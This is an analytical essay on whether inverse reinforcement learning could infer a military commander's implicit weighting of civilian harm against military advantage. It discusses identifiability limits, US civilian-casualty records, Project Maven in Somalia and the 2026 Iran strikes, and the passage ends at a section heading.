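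The researchers' data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who drove more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. The model had weights for types of road, speeds, numbers of lanes and turns. On trips held back from training, the route it rated most likely matched 79 per cent of the distance the driver actually took, compared with 72 per cent for a model that chose the fastest route. The researchers could also express the learned weights in seconds, so that a turn was equivalent to a certain amount of driving time. This is close to what someone studying commanders would want, an unstated rate at which people trade one kind of thing for another. But the comparison is limited, because the drivers' trades always involved time, which already has a unit.

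### One strike or a campaign

The single-choice method suits a single strike because the proportionality rule applies to each attack separately. But a campaign is a sequence of decisions, and analyzing them one at a time can give the wrong weighting.

Suppose a commander refuses to bomb an arms store today, with M = 8 and C = 4. Taken alone, the refusal implies that w is above 2. But the commander expects that within a week the neighbours will leave and the enemy will move some of the weapons, so a strike then would have M = 5 and C = 1. Waiting is better whenever 5 − w is greater than 8 − 4w, which is true for any w above 1. A commander with a weighting of 1.2 would therefore also refuse to strike today.

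Approvals can mislead in the other direction, by making w look lower than it is. Approving a strike on a radar with M = 3 and C = 2 seems to show that w is at most 1.5. But if destroying the radar makes possible a second strike with M = 9 and C = 2, the pair is worth carrying out at any w up to 3. This problem is smaller if the planners included what the second strike would add when they scored the radar. The option of waiting is harder to detect, because it may not be recorded in the file on today's strike.

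Cloning also gets worse over a sequence of decisions, because a small mistake can lead the learner into situations the expert never faced, where it makes further mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) cites a result from Ross and colleagues (2011) that the expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the sequence's length. If the learner can practise and ask the expert about the situations it gets into, the number grows only in proportion to the length. With a 1 per cent error rate, ten linked decisions could produce about one expected mistake in the worst case without that practice, and about a tenth of one with it, ignoring a constant.

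Inverse reinforcement learning would suit a campaign better in principle, but it needs a model of how each action changes the later options. The taxi researchers could use a road map for this. No comparable model exists for a war, and an analyst cannot rerun a campaign with the strikes in a different order. There are also few campaigns to learn from, whereas the taxi data contained about 13,000 trips. An analyst who wants to infer a legal weighting would therefore do better to start with single strikes and ask the staff, wherever possible, which decisions were really about timing.

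### The methods of 2025 and 2026

Matching features and maximum entropy are now mostly foundations for other methods. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) traces how both led to neural methods such as generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In GAIL, one network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner improves by making its behaviour harder to distinguish. Neural networks can represent much more complicated motives than a weighted sum can, but it is hard to read a rate of exchange from one.

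The logistic model is now standard in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, and developers fit a reward model in which the probability of each choice is a logistic function of the difference between the answers' scores. Approving a strike is the same kind of choice, with doing nothing as the rejected option. Sun and van der Schaar classify reinforcement learning from human feedback as inverse reinforcement learning, along with direct preference optimization, which adjusts the language model directly without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization would be a poor choice for learning from commanders' decisions because it leaves no separate model from which to read the weighting.

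Developers also choose which comparisons to ask people about. They often pick the pairs on which the current model is least certain, for much the same reason that the warehouse decision was more informative than another easy approval. An archive contains only strikes that came up during the war, but a researcher could also ask serving officers to judge invented strikes near the threshold.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) applies a method closely related to inverse decision theory to language models as decision-makers. It elicits a model's probability for each outcome, fits the relative weights on false alarms and misses that best explain the model's choices, and compares these with the weights the model reports when asked. The same design suits strike files, since the collateral damage estimate already records a belief about the outcome. Asking commanders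 to state a weighting, and comparing it with the fitted one, would take little extra work.

Inferred reward functions have also become easier to read. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the reward function as a short computer program. Given examples of expert and random behaviour, the model drafts several programs, which are scored on how well they assign high values to the expert's situations and low values to the rest. The model then rewrites the programs using the cases they got wrong, and the best go on to the next round. On a simulated four-legged robot, learners trained on these programs averaged 6,085 points with one of the two language models tested, against 5,521 for GAIL with 200 demonstrations. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL scored higher, 6,521 to 5,921. A program fitted to strike files could show the weighting explicitly, as a line multiplying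 expected deaths by 1.7, though the commander may never have reasoned that way.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest modern equivalent of the four-case table. Its method keeps every reward that fits the behaviour instead of picking one. Each demonstrator has a declared limit on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible, and each adds a constraint that can shrink the set of rewards but never enlarge it. The paper also constructs cases in which maximum-entropy estimates stay wrong by a fixed amount while the set of rewards converges on the right answer.

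Their limits apply to a demonstrator's performance as a whole, but the idea also works on single strikes. If the invented commander can be wrong by up to half a unit of surplus in any decision, approving the tunnel strike requires w to be at most 1.5, and refusing the mortar team strike requires it to be at least 1.25. Any weighting between the two fits all five decisions. But the half unit is a guess. If the true errors were larger, the range could exclude the right weighting, and the five files don't show the size of a commander's errors independently of w.

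## Why the same decisions fit many weightings

The invented commander approved the depot and the bridge, refused the command post and the mortar team, and so seemed to have a weighting between 1.5 and 2. To get that range, the analyst assumed that the staff had scored advantage on a sensible scale, that the commander believed the staff's casualty estimates, and that both refusals were judgments about civilian harm. The analyst can't confirm any of this from the four files. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the same decisions imply a different range.

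The problem is identifiability, meaning whether any amount of data could single out one weighting. More files help reduce uncertainty that comes from a small sample, but they can't distinguish between two weightings that predict the same decision on every possible strike.

### The scale of military advantage

If the staff had scored advantage out of 20 instead of 10, every M would double, and so would the ratios of M to C. The range for w would become 3 to 4, although nothing about the commander had changed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, regard this kind of ambiguity as unproblematic, because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the ranking of actions. With either scale, a planner who scores new strikes the same way gets the same answers. But nobody can compare a weighting of 1.75 from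 one headquarters with 3.5 from another without knowing how each scored advantage.

Stretching the scale unevenly is a bigger problem because it can change the predicted decisions. Another staff might rank the four strikes in the same order but record the squares of the scores: 36, 64, 36 and 9. To fit the past decisions, w must then be at most 16 for the approvals and above 7.2 for the refusals. Suppose a new strike has an original score of 2 and one expected death. Every weighting in the original range predicts that the commander would approve it, but its squared score is only 4, so every weighting in the new range predicts a refusal. More files would show which rule predicts the commander better, but the weighting would still depend on the scale somebody chose.

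### A commander who distrusts the estimate

Suppose instead that the commander thinks the staff always overestimates casualties, and privately halves every figure.

| Target | M | Staff's C | Commander's C | Decision | What follows for w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 6 | 2 | 1 | Approved | at most 6 |
| Bridge | 8 | 4 | 2 | Approved | at most 4 |
| Command post | 6 | 5 | 2.5 | Refused | above 2.4 |
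| Mortar team | 3 | 2 | 1 | Refused | above 3 |

This commander's true weighting is between 3 and 4. An analyst who uses the staff's figures still gets 1.5 to 2.

If the commander believes a fraction k of the staff's estimate C, the commander approves a strike whenever M ≥ wkC, so w and k affect the decision only through their product. A commander with w = 1.75 who accepts the estimates makes the same choice on every strike as one with w = 3.5 who halves them, so no one could tell them apart from their decisions, however many files were available.

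While the same commander works with the same staff, the mistake does no visible harm because the fitted weighting predicts decisions well. But suppose the staff adopts a better method of estimation, which the commander trusts. For a strike with M = 10 and C = 5, the fitted weighting of 1.75 requires 8.75 units of advantage, so the strike passes. The commander, who now expects all five deaths, requires 17.5 units and would refuse. The fitted weighting is too low because the analyst mistook the commander's earlier doubt about the estimated deaths for willingness to cause them.

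Economists have the same difficulty. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count the unknowns in the standard model of a person making a series of decisions: the rewards, the person's beliefs about what each action leads to, and how heavily the person discounts the future. With ten possible situations and two actions, their formula gives 211 unknowns, while the person's behaviour provides only ten choice probabilities. Economists usually deal with this by assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. If a person's goal is known, it's sometimes possible to infer their beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study that did this for tennis players' beliefs about their own serves, since a server obviously wants to win the game. A commander's beliefs and values are both unknown in advance.

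Inattention can also make the same decisions fit different weightings. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of a choice as a default tendency plus the true difference in value multiplied by the person's attention to it. If officers split evenly on a strike, the harm and advantage may be finely balanced, or the officers may have missed a large difference because the evidence for it was on page 40 of the file. The choices alone can't separate attention, value and default. A commander who tends to approve whatever the legal adviser has cleared would therefore seem to give harm less weight than they do. Each time attention halved, even an analyst who knew its level would need about four times as many decisions to estimate the weighting as precisely.

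### Orders, weapons and alternatives

A refusal limits w only if the commander refused because of the harm. If the mortar team escaped because no suitable weapon was in range, that file no longer counts, and the lower limit falls from 1.5 to 1.2, the limit from the command post file. The attack on the command post, with five expected deaths, may have needed a higher headquarters' approval under the casualty cut-off value, and the target may have moved before anyone answered. In that case the command post file doesn't count either, and the lower limit falls to zero. Approvals can mislead in the same way. If a superior ordered the attack on the bridge, the upper limit rises from 2 to 3.

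The commander may also have had a better option than the proposed strike. Suppose a smaller bomb would have given the command post strike an M of 5 and a C of 2. The smaller bomb is better when 5 − 2w is greater than 6 − 5w, which means when w is above one third. Refusing the larger bomb therefore shows only that w is above one third. The duty to take feasible precautions encourages such refusals, so a careful commander's files may contain many of them.

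The formula M − wC leaves out such alternatives because it gives every refusal a value of zero. Rawat and Rust call an option with an assumed value an anchor, and warn that a wrong anchor can produce wrong rewards even when the model fits the behaviour perfectly. The anchor is believable in a study they describe of people reading serialised fiction, because a reader who gives up on a story gets nothing more from it. It is harder to justify for a commander, who may refuse a strike and attack the same target the next morning.

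Analysts can also assume that the commander considered options the commander never saw. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more.

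Suppose the armoury held a smaller bomb that would have given the bridge strike an M of 7 and a C of 3. If the commander considered it and still chose the larger one, then 8 − 4w is at least 7 − 3w, so w is at most 1. If the planners never offered it, the approval shows only that w is at most 2. An analyst who has the armoury's inventory but no record of the briefing could easily infer the limit of 1 when only the limit of 2 is justified.

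Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in simulation, with a robot inferring preferences from a person's routes across small grids that contained lava. The median loss was zero for every type of error they tried. They also proved that the losses and gains average out if the person would have made the same choice from either set of options and each set is equally likely to be the real one. The worst results came when the robot wrongly thought the best route was available to the person and also left out routes that the person did have. The person's choice could then look like the worst one possible, and the robot would infer the opposite of what the person wanted.

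### How far the ambiguity extends

Several theorems describe the general problem, and they threaten a proportionality weighting to different degrees.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. One of them is zero everywhere, because every policy then earns the same total. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes that this makes the zero reward a solution to every such problem. Here, M − wC excludes it by fixing the value of one unit of advantage at 1. The zero reward also fits the decisions less well under the logistic model. A commander who cared about nothing would have a 50 per cent chance of approving each strike, which gives the four decisions a joint probability of 0.06, compared with 0.40 at the best weighting.

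For sequences of decisions, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that behaviour identifies the reward only up to a "state-dependent potential". In a campaign, an analyst could add 5 points for opening a road and then subtract 5 points, adjusted for any discounting, from whatever the commander does next. The two changes cancel, so the best decision at each step stays the same. A strike scored on its own has no next step to subtract the points from, which is another reason to begin with single strikes.

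Armstrong and Mindermann prove more broadly that any behaviour can come from any set of wants, given some procedure for turning wants into actions. The procedure includes all of a person's biases and mistakes, and it can ignore the wants and simply output the observed behaviour. A commander with a weighting of 100 therefore fits the four files, if that commander's biases and mistakes lead to the same decisions.

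Preferring the simplest explanation of a commander's decisions does not rule out absurd ones, as Armstrong and Mindermann show. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Running any complete explanation produces the behaviour, so describing the behaviour takes hardly more code than the explanation does. A few more lines turn that description into an absurd explanation, such as "this commander wants nothing and happens to do this", so the absurd explanation is never much longer than the simplest one.

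They also show that simplicity cannot separate a set of values from its exact opposite. Take a commander who values M − wC and picks the better option. Reverse the values, so that this person wants civilian deaths and military failure, and have them always pick the worse option. The decisions are identical, and the program is longer by about two minus signs. (These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could build a language in which the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones.)

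No one would believe in the reversed commander, because of what people already know about commanders rather than anything in the files. Armstrong and Mindermann call such background knowledge "normative assumptions" and think that everyone uses it to interpret other people. It rules out the absurd cases but is less useful for deciding whether a particular colonel halves the casualty estimate. Simplicity may favour the wrong answer in that case, since "believes the estimate" is a shorter description than "believes half the estimate".

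Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions from 0, when they rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated functions are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that if an analyst is even slightly wrong about the probabilities a person used, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one.

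Different weightings can fit the same decisions because a commander's choices show only the average value of a strike over its possible outcomes. Suppose the choices show that a strike is worth 1 point on average, and the analyst thinks the commander put the chance of a secondary explosion at 10 per cent. The strike might be worth 2 points without an explosion and −8 with one, because 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1. Values of 102 and −908 would give the same average. But if the chance is really 11 per cent, the strike is worth 0.9 points under the first pair of values and −9.1 under the second.

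They prove a similar result for small errors in assumptions about how much a person discounts the future, which matters in campaigns. They also show that small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as serious under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, as it does in the logistic model. Someone who barely prefers striking will behave almost identically to someone who barely prefers not striking, although their preferences are opposite.

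These are worst cases over every possible reward function. The formula M − wC rules out most of the troublesome ones, including values like 102 and −908, because it gives every expected death the same weight. Under that formula, if a commander believes deaths will be 90 per cent of the estimate, the analyst will set w 10 per cent too low, so the error in w is proportional to the error about the commander's belief. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their results, provided the true reward is among those left. They also report that an error about how noisy a person's choices are is harmless in the logistic type of model. It changes the apparent values of advantage and harm by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same if the analyst estimates both. The theorems are therefore a weaker objection to learning w than the ordinary possibility that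 the commander believed deaths would be half the estimate.

### What a staff could do about it

The most direct remedy is for commanders to write down, before deciding, their own estimates of the civilian deaths and the advantage they expect, next to the staff's figures. If the invented commander had written 1, 2, 2.5 and 1, the analyst would have recovered the range of 3 to 4. The record would also need to include the options presented at the briefing and a reason for each refusal, such as excessive harm, no suitable weapon, an order from above, or a better alternative.

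This would take a few minutes per strike, but getting honest entries may be harder. A commander who writes "I expect half of this" creates evidence for a later inquiry, and copying the staff's number would be safer. People also explain their decisions in ways that suit them, so the entries would have to be made at the time. Recording how long the commander spent on the file would help too. In perceptual judgments that Xing analysed, response times carried information about how large a difference people saw, which their individual choices did not.

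Another remedy is to use cases in which everyone knows the probabilities. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites Laidlaw and Russell's work on uncertain decisions as an example of how a better model of people can improve the inference. A staff could give commanders invented strikes with stated probabilities, such as a 20 per cent chance that a family of five is at home, which makes the expected number of deaths one. Suppose a commander's weighting is 3.5 in these exercises but 1.75 when fitted to their real files. If the commander weighs harm the same way in both settings, they must be halving the staff's estimates of expected deaths in the real cases.

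The army would have to release experienced officers for long enough to judge a few dozen difficult cases each, and then repeat the exercise. According to the same paper, methods of this kind assume the person's behaviour stays fixed, but a commander six months into a tour may well have changed. An officer may also be more careful, or more generous, at a desk than on operations.

An analyst could instead report every weighting that fits. If the commander believes between half and all of each estimate, and the mortar team may have escaped because no weapon was available to strike it, then w lies between 1.2 and 4. This commander would accept a strike expected to kill ten civilians for 40 units of advantage and reject it for 12, but the range of w gives no answer for values in between. Someone would have to defend the assumption that the commander believes at least half of each estimate. The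 staff would also have to accept a tool that often gives no answer, probably in the cases where they most want one.

Even when past decisions fit many weightings, wk is enough to predict what the same commander would do with the same staff's estimates. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps model that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. A recommendation can be good even if the model does not separate a dislike of hills from a mistaken belief about how long hills take. A legal weighting does need to be separated from such errors, because the planner wants to apply it to other people's estimates.

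Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, offers a way to test decision-makers' beliefs. He studies New York judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial, based partly on the risk that they won't return to court. He proves that, without further assumptions, a judge's choices are always consistent with accurate beliefs, because unusual values or private information could explain any pattern.

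Rambachan therefore adds two assumptions. The first is that some facts about a defendant, such as past failures to appear, may affect the judge's prediction but not how much the judge minds a failure. The second is that the data can limit how often the detained defendants would have failed to appear, because the courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Among defendants who are alike in everything that might affect the judge's values, a judge makes a detectable mistake if those released fail to appear more often than those detained could have. At least 20 per cent of the judges made such mistakes between 2008 and 2013. Their beliefs about risk differed too little between predictably low-risk and predictably high-risk defendants.

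For strikes, the thickness of a building's walls might be a fact of this kind, since it changes how many people are likely to die but not how bad each death is. A commander who approved strikes on thin-walled buildings and refused equally valuable strikes that would have killed fewer people would be misjudging the casualties. To run the test, a staff would need reliable counts of the civilians killed in approved strikes, and similar proposals would have to reach different commanders more or less by chance, perhaps through a duty roster. A commander who passed might still have inaccurate beliefs, and failing would reveal a mistake about casualties but would not show whether the commander valued civilian lives correctly.

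### Whether one number is enough

The lack of a common unit for military advantage and civilian harm doesn't by itself stop an analyst from fitting w, although lawyers often object that the two are incommensurable. People who can't put a price on a friendship still accept some jobs abroad and turn down others, and may do so quite consistently. A fitted weighting would summarise the commander's choices without implying that a death equals 1.75 units on some common measure of value.

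The objection is stronger if commanders sometimes find neither option better. Suppose a commander can't say whether five deaths would be excessive for a strike with M = 8. Under a single weighting, this must be an exact tie, with w at 1.6, and raising M to 9 would favour striking. If the commander still can't say, there is no single rate. The commander may instead approve any strike with a ratio of M to deaths above 2, refuse any below 1.5, and decide either way in between.

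The four files fit that commander as well as they fit one with a sharp weighting of 1.75. More files would contain mixed decisions inside the band, but the logistic model would treat the mixture as noise and still produce one number. The difference would matter to lawyers because noise means that the commander is making mistakes near the threshold, while a band may be the room for judgment that the law leaves to reasonable commanders. An analyst could tell noise from a band only by asking commanders, for example by letting them record that a decision could have gone the other way.

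Xing gives an exact condition for when one score per option can represent a set of comparisons. Suppose officers compare strikes in pairs and say which is easier to justify. They prefer the depot to the bridge 73 per cent of the time, which is log-odds of 1, and they prefer the bridge to the command post equally often. If each strike has a single score, they must prefer the depot to the command post with log-odds of 2, or 88 per cent of the time. In general, the log-odds around every closed loop of comparisons must add up to zero. Votes on chatbot answers from the website Chatbot Arena failed this test by more than chance would explain.

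Ordinary strike files always pass the test because each one compares a single strike with doing nothing. The comparisons never form a loop, so some set of scores always fits them. For failure to be possible, a staff would have to ask its officers to compare strikes directly. If the officers then failed the test, harm and advantage might be impossible to combine into one score, but Xing shows that uneven attention produces the same pattern even when a true score exists. To help tell the two explanations apart, the officers would have to repeat the comparisons with enough time to read every file properly. If they still failed the test, uneven attention would be a less likely explanation, and the case against a single weighting would be much stronger.

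## What records exist and who can use them

Armed forces rarely publish files detailed enough to infer a weighting from. The best-known public collection consists of reviews the US military opened after someone reported civilian casualties.

At least 2,866 of these reviews exist for airstrikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Khan (2021) analysed 1,311 of them for the New York Times in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*. A review typically draws on the strike's planning file, so it preserves part of the decision record. The last column of this table is based on Khan's description of what the reviews usually contain.

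| Field | Why an analyst needs it | In the published reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral damage estimate | Supplies C | Usually included |
| Anticipated military advantage | Supplies M | Intelligence about the target, but no score mentioned |
| Commander's own forecast | Separates doubt about the estimate from a low weighting | Not mentioned |
| Alternatives considered | Show what the commander preferred the strike to | Steps taken to reduce harm, but no list of options |
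| Legal advice | Shows whether the commander was deferring to a lawyer | Not mentioned, although legal review was the last official step |
| Decision and reasons | Connect the choice to harm and advantage | Chat logs leading up to the strike |
| Later findings | Test the estimate | Included, often based on very short videos |

All the reviews start from a reported attack, so they are no help with refused targets.

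### The American casualty files

The released files run to more than 5,400 pages, and The New York Times' *The Civilian Casualty Files* warns that some documents are incomplete. In January 2017, an attack on a building in Mosul with three families inside killed eight civilians. The chat log included the number of men, women and children seen in the building before the attack, but the Pentagon redacted that number and the type of weapon.

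An analyst with a security clearance could read the redacted numbers, but other information is missing from the original records. Khan found that the forms have no boxes for the specific factors behind a mistake, and that the few spaces for causes or lessons are mostly empty or redacted. Many records lack attachments.

Even a complete estimate is useless for learning a weighting when it predicts no civilian deaths, because approving the strike is then consistent with every possible weighting. In 2015, American planners prepared a strike on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, with occupied apartment houses around it. The Dutch air force, which would drop the bombs, accepted only strikes with an expected toll of zero, so the planners changed the munitions until their model predicted no civilian deaths. When the factory was bombed, the explosives inside caused a huge secondary blast, and as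 many as 70 people died.

The estimate was much rougher for the overwhelming majority of strikes in that war, which were "dynamic", meaning that the military planned and carried them out within minutes or hours. The staff often relied on a quick look at a video feed, and some scans for civilians lasted only 11 seconds. If nobody appeared, an analyst might have entered C as zero, while a commander who knew that families slept indoors during the day might privately have expected two deaths.

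The later findings are also weak evidence. In the 1,311 reviews, investigators visited one strike site and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two cases. Where the military's finding didn't start from an outside investigation on the ground, Khan found nearly twice as many civilian casualties as the military had acknowledged. If the staff forecast four deaths, the official count was four and the true count was eight, the forecast would match the official count exactly but be half the true number.

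Matching a report of harm to a decision can also fail. The military rejected more than half of the cases it called "noncredible" because it found either no matching strike in the area or too many possible matches. Khan found numerous errors and omissions in the strike logs used for this search. Airwars, a group that documents civilian harm, reports that most reviews ended at a first checklist, where a single "no" was enough to dismiss the allegation. Airwars supplied information in 70 cases, and only seven went on to further review.

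*Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises the British defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm while it plans for more autonomous targeting. Even if the ministry kept good records of its forecasts and reasons for every strike, it could not tell whether the forecasts were consistently too low without a record of the harm.

### Reconstructing strikes in Somalia

Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct what a military's strikes did even when it publishes little. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) used Airwars data to study Project Maven, a Pentagon programme whose software picks out people and vehicles in drone video. The Intercept and Airwars published the study together. The Airwars version, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), cites a book by the journalist Katrina Manson to date the software's arrival in Somalia to December 2017.

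The study compares the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the numbers:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with only 64 strikes in the first period, a rise that large would appear by chance perhaps one time in four.

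The rules for strikes also changed around the same time. The Intercept (2020) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm noncombatants. Maven arrived nine months later, so the "before" period includes strikes under both sets of rules. Bot Mutiny adds that officers further down the chain of command gained the power to approve strikes, and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The data therefore support Shabibi's cautious conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, but they can't show that Maven increased it.

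The count also depends on which strikes are included. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007. The study's minimum for just four of those years is 104, presumably because it includes every alleged strike. Experts told The Intercept that looser targeting standards may also lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants. Looser standards could lower the forecasts of civilian deaths too, which would make commanders seem to demand more military advantage for each civilian death than they did.

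Reconstruction of this kind can't supply a staff's forecasts, but it could show that they are too low if the staff released them. Such a release has become less likely in Somalia. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command acknowledged 106 strikes there in 2026 up to early December, but that in 2025 it had stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm.

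### How thousands of strikes become a small sample

Suppose an army has complete files on 1,000 close cases, the kind that divide a staff. If it sorts them by ten types of target, five weapons and four settings, there are 200 combinations with an average of five cases each. When a commander approves about half of such strikes, the standard error of the approval rate within one combination is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 5) ≈ 0.22

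The standard error is the typical gap between the rate in the sample and the underlying rate. Three approvals out of five are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. To reduce the standard error to 0.05, the army would need 100 cases in each combination, or 20,000 in total.

This is compatible with the formula from Laidlaw and Russell, under which a few dozen close decisions could be enough, because their formula assumes one threshold for every case. If the commander applies the same weighting to a bridge in a desert and a workshop in a city, and the staff scores both on the same scale, all 1,000 cases help estimate one number and the sample is ample. It becomes small only if the weighting, or the commander's trust in the estimates, changes from one combination to another.

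Statisticians often compromise by pulling each combination's rate towards the overall average. Suppose the true rates differ between combinations with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best mixture then gives a weight of one sixth to the five local cases and five sixths to the overall average, and the typical error falls from 0.22 to about 0.09. The overall average alone would give an error of 0.10, so the five cases hardly help. The estimate for an unusual combination, such as a hospital that the enemy has taken over, would therefore be based mostly on ordinary targets.

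Decisions by the same commander also tend to resemble each other. If 20 commanders each made 50 of the decisions, and any two by the same commander had a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction would divide the sample size by 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9. The 1,000 decisions would then give about as much information as 170 independent ones for estimating a rate that holds across commanders.

The American campaign against Iran in 2026 might seem large enough to solve this. *Disruption, Change, and Opportunity in the Central Region* (Cooper, 2026), a written statement to the Senate on 14 May by the head of US Central Command, reported "over 13,500 strikes" in 38 days. This appears to be the earliest source for the total. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) also gives a total of 13,500 but links it to a Reuters report dated 20 March, when the campaign was only three weeks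 old, so the total must come from somewhere else.

Earlier official figures counted targets struck, which is a slightly different measure. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 6 April, lists more than 13,000. Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026) reports that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gave the same total two days later and said that 4,000 of the targets were dynamic. Neither figure is a count of decisions, since one approval can cover several strikes on the same base.

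At about 355 strikes a day, commanders probably approved many of them quickly or in batches. Many decisions would also have been easy, since a warship at sea usually has no civilians near it. If 7 per cent of the strikes were close cases with separate decisions and complete files, the whole 38-day campaign would provide roughly the 1,000 cases in the example, all from one war.

### What secrecy prevents

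An army has a good reason to keep its weighting secret. If it counts each expected civilian death as 1.75 units of advantage, it can't attack a depot worth 6 units once it expects the attack to kill four civilians. An enemy who knew the weighting and the depot's value could protect every such depot by keeping four civilians next to it. The army has the same reason to keep the files secret, because anyone with enough of them could estimate the weighting.

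Allies might try to enlarge the sample by pooling their records, but each would have to release its intelligence as well as its decisions. Hawija also shows why pooled records could mislead. If the Dutch refused every strike with even one expected death, a model fitted to those refusals would assign an extremely high weighting to civilian deaths, even though the pilots and planners were following a national policy. Allies could instead protect their files by exchanging only their fitted weightings, but they would then need a common scale for military advantage.

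Outside auditors can wait years for access. The New York Times began requesting the reviews in March 2017, had to sue, and by December 2021 had received fewer than half of those known to exist. Insiders' findings may also go unpublished. Lawrence Lewis, a former government adviser, looked for patterns across the reviews as part of a 2018 study by the Joint Chiefs. He told Khan that the final report left out almost all of his findings.

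Some later findings do become public. In a report required by Congress, the U.S. accepted that two American strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). The report appeared only in August 2026, first as a leak. Cooper acknowledged in May that the military hadn't fully investigated every allegation of civilian harm in Iran, as MEAWW's *'A generation to rebuild'* (2026) reported. A model trained soon after a campaign would lack many of these findings.

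Lawyers also need access to these records, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be unlawful. A lawyer checking a learned weighting would want to read the cases behind it, including the legal advice, which governments guard closely. At the May hearing, Senator Tim Kaine complained that the administration would not show committee members the legal opinion justifying the war (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). Legal advice on individual strikes is unlikely to be easier to obtain.

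### Exercises, invented cases and software logs

Exercises avoid several of these problems. A staff can write cases without using real intelligence, share them with allies, and record every field. If 40 officers all judged the same 25 cases, the staff would have 1,000 decisions, 40 on each case. The standard error near an approval rate of one half would be about 0.08 per case, compared with 0.22 for the combinations in the archive.

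Officers may still judge differently at a desk than on operations. War games restore some of the pressure, because refusing a strike can put a player at a disadvantage later, but they produce fewer decisions per day and the game's designer determines the consequences. Exercises would be more convincing if the same officers' judgments matched their decisions on real strikes, but checking this requires records of those strikes.

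A computer can also generate both the cases and the answers. A model trained on them will at best recover the weighting that the programmer put in, as Maathuis's programs recovered an expert rule, so even a large number of simulated files adds no information about real commanders. Simulated files are still useful for testing the method. An analyst can create a simulated commander with a weighting of 1.75 who halves the casualty estimates, add gaps like those in the real files, and see how far the fitted weighting is from 1.75.

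The most promising substitute may be automatic logging. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven, combined radar signals, drone and satellite imagery, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield in Iran. Similar software could record what was on the screen when the commander decided, which options the software offered, and how long the file was open. The American reviews lack these fields, among others, and staff would not have to do extra work to collect them.

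However, a log of what was on the screen can include things the commander didn't notice. In February 2017, American forces in Mosul struck a car they had mistaken for a car bomb. People standing on the pavement were visible in the video, but nobody mentioned them in the chat before the strike, and the military later found that the attack had killed or injured five people near the car. If an analyst counted those five from stored video and entered them as C, the approval would look like a decision to accept five civilian casualties, even though the targeting team had apparently not noticed them.

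The software can also influence the decisions it records. Hudson reports that American forces used Maven and Anthropic's Claude to suggest coordinates and rank targets in Iran. If commanders tend to approve the top-ranked targets, a model trained on the logs would partly learn the earlier software's ranking. A staff could measure this effect by having officers in exercises judge the same strikes with and without the ranking.

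Logs also have to be preserved. Khan found cases in which units could not or would not find their strike footage, or had not kept it as required. Automatic storage would prevent some losses from people forgetting to save files, but the files would need protection against deletion by the units whose decisions they record.

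## Missing refusals and other selection in the records

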